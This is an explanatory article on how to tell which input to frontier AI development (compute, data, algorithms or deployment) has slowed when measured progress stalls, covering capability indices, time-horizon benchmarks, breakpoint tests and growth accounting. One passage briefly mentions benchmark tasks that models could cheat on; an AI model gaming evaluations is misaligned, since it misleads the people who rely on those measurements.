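# Diagnosing which part of frontier AI development slows when progress stalls

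## The components of AI development and what counts as a slowdown

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given date. At present they are large neural networks, trained by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on huge collections of text, images and code. Writers on the subject usually attribute their rapid improvement to three inputs: compute (processing power), data and algorithms. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) both list these three. Compute has grown enormously. Training the Perceptron Mark I, a neural network of 1957, took around 700,000 arithmetic operations. For OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, Henshall gives an estimate of 21 septillion (2.1 × 10²⁵).

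Deployment, the release and use of models, should be counted alongside these inputs because a laboratory can keep improving its models while the public sees nothing new. Any of the four components can slow while the others continue. Capability indices, which combine many test scores into one number, showed no general stall up to autumn 2026, but some components have slowed on their own. The cause of a slowdown can't be determined from test scores, so diagnosing it requires measuring each component separately and defining "slowing" carefully.

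### From investment to a released model

Developing a frontier model starts with paying for buildings and chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost of a large data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The sites in its database take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, including projected dates. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the building shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets and that the wait for power averages four years nationally. Both sets of figures could be right if the developers of the biggest AI sites get power faster than the average customer, or join the queue for it well before they start construction.

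OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A finished data centre therefore usually adds to their compute only once they rent capacity in it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, so world chip sales can rise or fall without a matching change in one laboratory's compute budget.

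Laboratories spend most of their research compute on experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to trials of new methods at various scales, synthetic data (material that models generate for training other models) and basic research. The same calculation, using stock-market filings from two Chinese developers, puts final runs at 22.6% of this spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

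The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the remaining stages. Staff collect, filter and de-duplicate the data. Pre-training, the long first pass over that data, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Engineers combine the result with a chat interface, filters and tools, and the company releases it to customers or only to its own staff. According to the report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. An analyst who tracked only the size of pre-training runs would therefore miss much of the activity.

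Each component has its own units. Analysts measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) and divide it by purpose. Training compute goes into producing the released models, experimental compute into research runs that do not produce a released model, and inference compute into running trained models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x.

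Data covers the amount and quality of training material, including reinforcement-learning environments, which are automatically scored tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. The amount is fairly easy to measure, and Bengio and colleagues report that training datasets have grown about 2.5x a year. Quality is harder to measure because the main test is to train a model on the data and measure its performance.

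For algorithms, the usual measure is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates a rate of about 3x a year with a training job that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 but would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the name is a little misleading, because better data also cuts the compute needed and most estimates combine the effects of data and algorithms. The estimates are also very uncertain. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of 2x to 6x a year, while the best guess in the Epoch AI essay is around 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

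Deployment can be measured by release dates, restrictions on access, the capacity to serve users, and the number of people and firms using the models. A change in deployment affects who can use the best existing model and when, but not what the model can do. Widespread adoption can take years. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely.

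### Slowdowns, stalls and pauses

A slowdown is a lasting fall in a quantity's growth rate, though the quantity may still be rising fast. A stall is growth close to zero over a stated period. In Epoch AI's series for new AI computing capacity, quarterly additions grew roughly 6x in 2023 and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, which is a clear slowdown but far from a stall. The OECD makes the same distinction for capabilities in its scenarios for AI in 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Capabilities stay largely unchanged if progress stalls, as airliner speeds did after about 1960, and keep improving at a reduced pace if it slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did after its golden era.

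A delay that lowers the level of compute is easy to mistake for a fall in its growth rate, because the two can look the same in a single year of data. Suppose two laboratories each plan to grow their compute 4x a year. One opens a new data centre six months late, while the other's growth drops permanently to 2x a year. After one year, both have half the compute they planned. After three years, the first still has half of what it planned, while the second has an eighth.

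Something similar may be happening with the largest data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expects no site to be meaningfully larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then expects the record to return to its trend as bigger sites open. The record would therefore stall for a year or so, even though Epoch AI forecasts no lasting slowdown. The largest site is also an imperfect proxy for the largest training run, because companies can spread a run over several sites.

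Causes of a slowdown differ in whether anyone could remove them at will. Some are physical limits or close to it. Chips cannot train models without electricity, and training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020 to longer runs and considers runs significantly longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. A deliberate pause, like those that laboratories imposed on some of their training in 2026, can look the same as a physical limit in a chart of released models, but it leaves the chips in place and ends when somebody decides to end it. Commercial caution falls somewhere in between. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars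 and uncertain returns to proceed in steps, checking the revenue from one round of products before paying for the next round of hardware.

### The slowest component and the binding constraint

The component that slows first is not necessarily the one holding progress back. Economists would call the latter the binding constraint, meaning the component that would speed up progress most if there were more of it. One series of measurements is enough to find a slowdown, but finding the binding constraint is much harder because it requires estimating what would happen if a laboratory had more of one component and the same amount of everything else.

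OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows that capability can rise while training compute falls. OpenAI had historically raised training compute about 100x with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* treats GPT-5 as an exception, trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 nevertheless beats GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, as Bengio and colleagues note. The drop in training compute was not enough to stop progress, though more compute might still have helped.

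A compute shortage can also look like a problem with algorithms, because testing new algorithms takes compute. If a laboratory moves chips from experiments to paying customers, it may develop fewer new methods even while its total compute grows as fast as ever. Algorithmic progress would then slow first, but the remedy would be more compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a version of this problem, in which the need for compute-heavy experiments might limit how far automated research could speed up AI progress without more hardware. The paper counts this among the strongest objections to such an acceleration but concludes that it is unconvincing. How tightly compute constrains algorithmic research remains contested, and a record of which component slowed first would not settle the matter.

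### Why the total cannot identify the cause

Researchers often combine compute and algorithms into one number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, using a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. They were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more, because they regarded the 25-fold figure as conservative and did not know how well it represented AI as a whole.

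Suppose a laboratory's training compute grows 4x a year and its algorithms, in the broad sense that includes data, improve 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12x a year. If that figure drops to 6x one year, compute growth may have fallen to 2x while algorithms still improved 3x, or compute may still have grown 4x while algorithms improved only 1.5x. Both may also have slowed, for example to about 2.8x and 2.1x. Any two rates with a product of 6 fit the total, so measuring the total more precisely would not show which component slowed.

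Data and deployment make the diagnosis harder. The original 3x might consist of 1.5x from new methods and 2x from better data. If the data then stopped improving, the total would again be 4 × 1.5 × 1 = 6x. Or all the inputs might grow as before while the laboratory takes longer to release its models. At 12x a year, a doubling takes about 3.3 months. If the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grew by that much over the year, outsiders who could test only released models would see growth of 6x.

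The multiplication is a simplification because it assumes that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI describes evidence that some innovations save more in larger training runs. If so, slower compute growth would also reduce measured algorithmic progress, so the two unknowns would not be independent. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation built around effective compute, leaves out limits on data availability, arguing that few factors rival adjusted compute in predictive power. That may be good enough for forecasting total progress, but a diagnosis that leaves out data limits could miss the cause of a slowdown.

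The cause matters for forecasts because the same 6x growth can lead to quite different futures. If a late data centre holds compute growth to 2x for one year and growth then returns to 4x, effective compute grows 6 × 12 × 12 = 864 times over three years, half the 1,728 times that the old trend implied. The laboratory reaches 1,728 times about three months late and falls no further behind. If instead researchers are running out of ideas and algorithms stay at 1.5x a year, effective compute grows 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times over three years, an eighth of the old trend's total. The laboratory then reaches 1,728 times about 14 months late, and the gap keeps widening.

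A lasting slowdown in compute growth could slow AI progress more than this arithmetic suggests. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, so a shortage of compute eventually slows the discovery of new methods too. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that AI agents will reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the past trend implies. This forecast depends on their assumption that compute, not human or AI labour, limits research on algorithms.

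### Indicators and delays

Changes in different components take very different amounts of time to affect released models, so the timing of a slowdown is a clue to its cause. Disappointing releases this year could result from a construction decision three years ago or a method that failed last quarter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that better training algorithms can be used in the very next training run. Savings in inference cut running costs immediately.

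The hardware figures vary in quality. Epoch AI dates construction from satellite images, permits and company statements, but it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation unless cooling or power equipment is late. It also assumes three months between the sale of a chip and its use, and one quarter between research spending and release.

| Component | Indicators | Typical delay before a change reaches released models |
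|---|---|---|
| Compute: data centres | Capital spending, permits, satellite images, site power | 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt, plus training time |
| Compute: chips | Chip sales, rental contracts | About 3 months from sale to operation, plus training time |
| Compute: training and experiments | Research compute spending, estimated FLOP per model | About a quarter, sometimes several months |
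| Data | Dataset size, spending on data, supply of reinforcement-learning environments | Until the next training run ends; pre-training alone takes weeks or months |
| Algorithms (estimates usually include data quality) | Training compute needed for a fixed capability | Until the next training run ends; none for savings in inference |
| Deployment | Release dates, access limits, serving capacity, number of users | None for release itself; wide adoption can take years |

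## Detecting a slowdown in measured capability

Test scores are the usual evidence that progress has slowed, but they cannot show which component has slowed. Any single benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) also separates models only over a narrow range of capability. GPT-2, released in 2019, was far more capable than its predecessor GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Recent models come close to full marks on many older tests. Measuring growth over several years therefore requires combining many benchmarks.

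### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined them with a single equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is the fraction of a benchmark that a model gets right. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which reflects how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, α is large and scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability.

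C, D and α all have to be estimated from the data. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so the method relies on overlap. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale if each shares a benchmark with a third model. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A least-squares fit then finds the values that match the predicted scores to the real ones as closely as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values.

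The prediction depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change it. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The equation does not include dates, so this steady rise is a finding rather than an assumption. Epoch AI's running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses the same model in different units. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, its scale is defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

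The scale is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues refitted it 100 times on random subsets of them, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original estimate. However, a single number loses information about a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for example, did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The fit also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. This is a problem for detecting a slowdown, which depends on the most recent part of the series.

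### Testing for a change of slope

To detect a change in the rate of progress, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and estimate the breakpoint's date from the data. They count an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds a threshold, which they set at 2 for the real data.

The method was tested on simulated histories with known answers. In each one, benchmark difficulty rose steadily, while model capability rose steadily and then sped up. Each simulated model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and scores close to 0% or 100% were dropped before the whole procedure was run. Under moderate noise, the method detected a doubled slope within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Going from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection 4.1 times slower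 on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The test's speed came with many false alarms. On histories with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If one period in five contained an acceleration and the test caught every one, then out of 100 periods it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so about 60% of its alarms would be false. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible changes for closer study.

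On real data, the test found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That ratio of 1.95 narrowly misses the test's threshold for counting as a change. Including sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024. A separate analysis by Epoch AI also found a change in April 2024, from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15. It also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The agreement is reassuring, but the results are not independent, because they largely measure the same models on similar skills.

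Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, checked how well each curve predicted the following months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from using one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, and their line was two to three times as steep.

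Jumps like this can produce an apparent slowdown later. An analyst who fits a line through a period containing a jump gets a slope that is too steep. When the next period has no jump, the slope falls, and progress appears to have slowed even if the underlying rate never changed.

All of these results concern acceleration. Ho and colleagues simulated no slowdowns, and six of Epoch AI's eight curves can only stay straight or bend upwards. The pair of lines and the breakpoint curve could bend downwards, but neither study gives a detection time or a false-alarm rate for slowdowns. The published figures do not apply directly to a slowdown, because halving a slope of 15 points a year changes it by 7.5 points, half as much as doubling it does. If data arrive steadily and noise is constant, the error in a slope shrinks with the 1.5th power of time, so a change half as large takes about 1.6 times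 as long to detect. A detection time of two to three months would become roughly three to five, still with many false alarms.

### How long a halving would take to show

A simple calculation gives a better idea of the delay when the analyst wants fewer false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the ECI rises 15 points a year, eight record-breaking models appear each year at even intervals, and their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. These assumptions are close to the actual data. Epoch AI lists 13 record models over the 21 months to June 2026, and their scatter around its fitted line works out at about 1.2 points.

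The standard error of a fitted slope is the scatter divided by √Σ(t − t̄)², where t is each record's date in years and t̄ is the average date. For n records spaced an eighth of a year apart, the sum under the root is n(n² − 1)/(12 × 64). Four records give a standard error of 5.4 points a year, which is too large to reliably detect a drop of 7.5. Eight records reduce it to 1.9. The last column below gives the chance that a true halving would produce a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, the conventional cut-off.

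| Records since the slowdown | Months | Standard error (points a year) | Chance of detecting a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5.4 | 29% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 51% |
| 6 | 9 | 2.9 | 74% |
| 7 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 8 | 12 | 1.9 | 98% |

So a halving needs roughly seven to nine months to show, and an unlucky analyst would wait longer.

The calculation ignores several things that would lengthen the wait. It treats the old slope and the date of the slowdown as known, but both must be estimated from the same noisy data, and trying many possible dates raises the chance of a false alarm. It also assumes that errors in different scores are independent, although the models share benchmarks. Globaia notes that Epoch AI refits the whole index as models and benchmarks arrive, which can move earlier scores by a few points. Slower progress would also mean fewer new records, so the analyst would have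 less data when more was needed.

However, the calculation overstates the detection time in one respect, because it fits a fresh line to the new records without requiring that line to start where the old one ended. An analyst who knew the old trend and the break date exactly could detect a halving after about three records, or four and a half months. Nobody has such exact knowledge, but this suggests that a test designed for slowdowns could take somewhat less than seven months.

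### How measurements produce false stalls

Benchmark scores can flatten because models already answer nearly every question correctly. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and would score 87.5% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. A model one year further along the trend would score 97.3%, and one two years further along would score 99.5%. Capability would grow equally in both years, but the score would rise by about ten points in the first year and about two in the second. A combined index corrects for this only as long as it includes tests that are still hard for the best models.

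Faulty questions make the line flatten sooner. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, even a perfect model will score about 90%. The equation allows scores up to 100%, so the fit treats 90% as an ordinary result and places the model a fixed distance (2.2/α) above the benchmark's difficulty. That benchmark then gives every better model the same placement. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks have high error rates.

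The time horizon also ran into a limit, because measuring it requires enough long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks that people have also attempted and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026), but its next progress report described even this larger set as nearly saturated (METR 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so any stronger model would have received much the same estimate, and a chart of the results would have gone flat.

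That ceiling applies to the older task set. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The problem remains, however. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same update, warns in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

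Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model series improving at a constant rate would move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then appear to slow down.

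Changes in test conditions can have a similar effect. In its January update, METR switched to different evaluation software and rewrote or removed tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. It re-estimated 14 models under the new conditions, which was the right remedy, and its estimates for earlier models moved somewhat. If it had compared new models under the new conditions with old models under the old ones, that shift would have looked like a change in the rate of progress.

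Errors that affect all models equally distort the trend much less. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all horizons by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. He could not test whether METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks. If they did, their times would understate the length of those tasks in particular, and the slope would be wrong too.

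Finally, records come at irregular intervals. In the ECI data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, the latest record dates from 9 June, 84 days earlier. A gap of that length isn't unusual, since the same trend includes gaps of 96 and 104 days in late 2024 and early 2025. The record can also stand still when one company is far ahead and the others are catching up. After GPT-4, the record rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, and commentators reported a stall, but Anthropic's best model gained 7 points between July 2023 and February 2024.

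Evaluators can also introduce gaps in the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited staff capacity may delay measurements or cause METR to skip releases. Epoch AI partly corrects for irregular timing by drawing a line between successive records and comparing daily values, so that a burst of releases is not mistaken for faster progress. This method cannot fill in the period after the latest record, which is where a new slowdown would be.

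### Rising inference spending can hide a slowdown

The opposite mistake is to miss a real slowdown because models use more computation on each question. A model that reasons for longer, or makes several attempts and picks the best, usually scores higher without any improvement in its training. When Ho and colleagues had results for one model under several settings, they used the highest. That makes sense for measuring a model's best performance, but the capability trend then includes gains from increased inference computation.

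Suppose better training adds 10 ECI points a year and each tenfold increase in inference spending adds 5. A laboratory that raises its spending per question tenfold every year gains 15 points a year. If the gains from training then halve, the laboratory can still gain 15 points a year by raising spending per question a hundredfold each year. The slowdown in training would not show up in the laboratory's ECI scores until it could no longer afford those increases.

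The ECI scores contain hints of this. OpenAI sells several models in a standard version and a Pro version that uses more computation per answer. In Epoch AI's data, the Pro version led by 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for GPT-5.5. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the Pro versions' scores rose at about 18 points a year and the standard versions' at about 15. This is weak evidence, because the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the individual scores and the standard versions may use more inference compute than they once did. But the choice of version can change the apparent trend, since the Pro versions set the records.

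Testing every model at a fixed inference budget, or at several budgets with a separate series for each, would separate the effect of inference spending from that of other changes. Epoch AI notes that the switch to reasoning models coincided with heavier inference spending and more reinforcement learning, so Epoch cannot determine from its analysis how much each contributed to the acceleration.

### The trend in late 2026

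The broad indices show no sign of a slowdown. In Epoch AI's latest fit, the ECI frontier has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The highest score in that data, 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, is slightly above the fitted line.

Epoch AI also publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record model at each date, which can be used to detect a slowdown. If progress had stopped completely after 9 June, a new model that matched the record would have fallen below the interval in mid-September, a little over three months later. If growth halved, the frontier would take about seven months to fall below the interval, close to the estimate from the illustrative calculation. For the end of 2026, the line predicts a score of 169.9, with an interval from 166.2 to 176.3.

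The time horizon shows a similar trend. In METR's earlier data, task length doubled about every seven months at first and about every four months from 2024. Newsroom America reports that the November update still finds exponential growth in some capabilities. Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement, so this finding may not apply to every capability.

Progress at Anthropic may even have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Its main estimate, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was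 not the reason and attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks too much is missing from the report. The shape of the trend is also disputed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. An informal re-plot by dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, shows both a jump and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which is still an acceleration, but a smaller one.

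Anthropic's rate of progress could have doubled while the public record rose steadily. Of the 13 models that set records in Epoch AI's latest trend, ten came from OpenAI and only one from Anthropic, and the trend excludes unreleased models. One leading laboratory could also slow down for months while its competitors kept the public record rising.

### Comparing slopes across skill areas

Breaking the trend down by skill gives a first clue to why it changed. More pre-training compute would probably improve a wide range of skills. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, so its effects should be concentrated there. Because the measures use different scales, only the ratio of later to earlier growth can be compared across them.

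| Measure | Skills tested | Change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, from Epoch AI | Broad, but weighted towards mathematics and coding | From 6 to 14 points a year with reasoning models |
| Time horizon, as Ho and colleagues report it | Software tasks | Doubling time from 7 months to 4 during 2024 |
| Combined mathematics index, from Epoch AI | Mathematics | Two to three times as fast with reasoning models |
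| WeirdML V2, from Epoch AI | Coding with five attempts and no outside tools | None found |

WeirdML is the exception, with no detected acceleration even though it involves code. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on working under the benchmark's tight limits. Those limits also restrict how much a model can gain from extra attempts, so an explanation based on inference spending would fit the result equally well. An acceleration may also have gone undetected because the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

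The same comparison would help to diagnose a slowdown. If mathematics and coding slowed while other skills kept their pace, the first causes to suspect would be the supply of reinforcement-learning environments or the methods for using them. If all skills slowed at once, that would point to something they share, such as pre-training compute or data, or to delayed releases. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a laboratory can shift its effort from one skill to another, and saturated mathematics tests would make progress in mathematics appear to slow.

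Skills that can't be scored automatically are harder to track. METR's November tasks included designing new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a performance gap at one point in time, but METR would have to repeat the tasks on successive models to find out whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding.

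Data from everyday work come closer to measuring a rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. We would expect this if training had favoured tasks with clear answers. However, four months at one company is a short record, and staff may have given the models harder work as the models improved.

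## Statistical decomposition of progress into compute, algorithms and data

A capability trend is more useful for diagnosis when the analyst also knows how much compute went into each model. If progress slows while training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, something other than training compute must have slowed. Statistical decomposition quantifies this reasoning, and outsiders can do it with published scores and estimates of training compute, without training any models. Its main weakness is that modest errors in the estimated return to compute (the capability that a given increase in compute adds) lead to very different conclusions.

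### Growth accounting

Economists developed growth accounting to explain why economies grow. They measure the growth of output, estimate how much of it came from extra capital and labour, and attribute the rest to productivity. They infer productivity from this residual rather than measuring it directly.

The AI version works the same way. An analyst measures the rise in capability, subtracts the growth in training compute multiplied by the return to compute, and treats the remainder as algorithmic progress. Suppose capability rises 10 points in a year in which training compute quadruples. If each doubling of compute adds 2 points, compute explains 4 points and the residual is 6. If each doubling adds 4 points, the same scores and compute figures give 8 points explained by compute and a residual of 2.

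The residual includes better algorithms and data, along with anything else that raises scores without appearing in the compute figures, such as longer reasoning at test time or undisclosed training runs. A fall in the residual could reflect smaller gains from any of these.

### Shapley attribution and the image-classification study

Subtraction works when the contributions are additive, but they often interact, because a better algorithm makes better use of extra compute. Suppose a model's accuracy depends on its algorithm and compute as follows.

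| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 40% | 52% |
| New algorithm | 60% | 80% |

Changing both the compute and the algorithm raises accuracy by 40 points. If the compute changes first, it adds 12 points and the new algorithm adds the other 28. If the algorithm changes first, each adds 20. Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Compute gets (12 + 20)/2 = 16 points, or 40% of the gain, and the algorithm gets (28 + 20)/2 = 24 points, or 60%. With three factors, there are six orders to average.

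Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used this method on more than a hundred models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection. They fitted an equation in which accuracy rises with training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication, and they treated the effect of the year as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's summary attributes about 45% of progress to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. They estimated that algorithmic progress was equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months.

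The split varies widely depending on which two models are compared. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet, the breakthrough model of 2012, to the later ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the still later BiT-L. The share fell because compute and data grew more between the second pair of models than between the first. It can't reflect an algorithmic slowdown, because the fitted equation gives algorithms the same rate of improvement every year. An analyst looking for a slowdown therefore needs growth rates, since a component's share can fall even when its rate of improvement hasn't.

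Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year. They warn readers not to conclude that the rate was constant.

### Applying the method to language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, moved the method from images to text. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next piece of text better. They started from this equation:

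L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), D is the amount of training text and Y is the year. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. Most versions of the equation omit it because the data were insufficient to estimate it precisely. The exponents α and β describe how much a bigger model and more text, respectively, reduce the loss. The rates a and b describe how fast the same parameters and text become more productive. Parameter efficiency then grows at a rate of a/α a year, and data efficiency at b/β.

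"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compared about 90 versions of its scaling-law equation and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved roughly every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to compute efficiency growing nearly 3x a year. The paper's Shapley analysis attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement to scaling and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

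These shares are not directly comparable with the image results because the two studies classify data differently. In the language study, a larger dataset counts as compute scaling, since training compute is roughly proportional to model size times dataset size (N × D). Better data counts as algorithmic progress because the equation cannot separate the effect of cleaner text from that of a better learning method. Neither study measures the contribution of data quality.

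The 2024 study also includes a small test of the kind needed to diagnose a slowdown. The share of progress due to algorithms had fallen over time, so Ho and colleagues checked whether innovation had slowed after the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most current language models. They split the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the rate of progress before and after. Progress was slightly faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They concluded that faster growth in compute was the likelier reason for the falling share. They also say that the test, which used eleven years of data, is too weak to rule out smaller changes and that the method is unsuited to short periods.

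### The 2025 estimate

In their later paper on joining benchmarks into one capability scale, Ho and colleagues used a simpler equation:

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability on that scale, F is its training compute in FLOP, and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the return to compute, and b is the model's algorithmic quality, including data quality.

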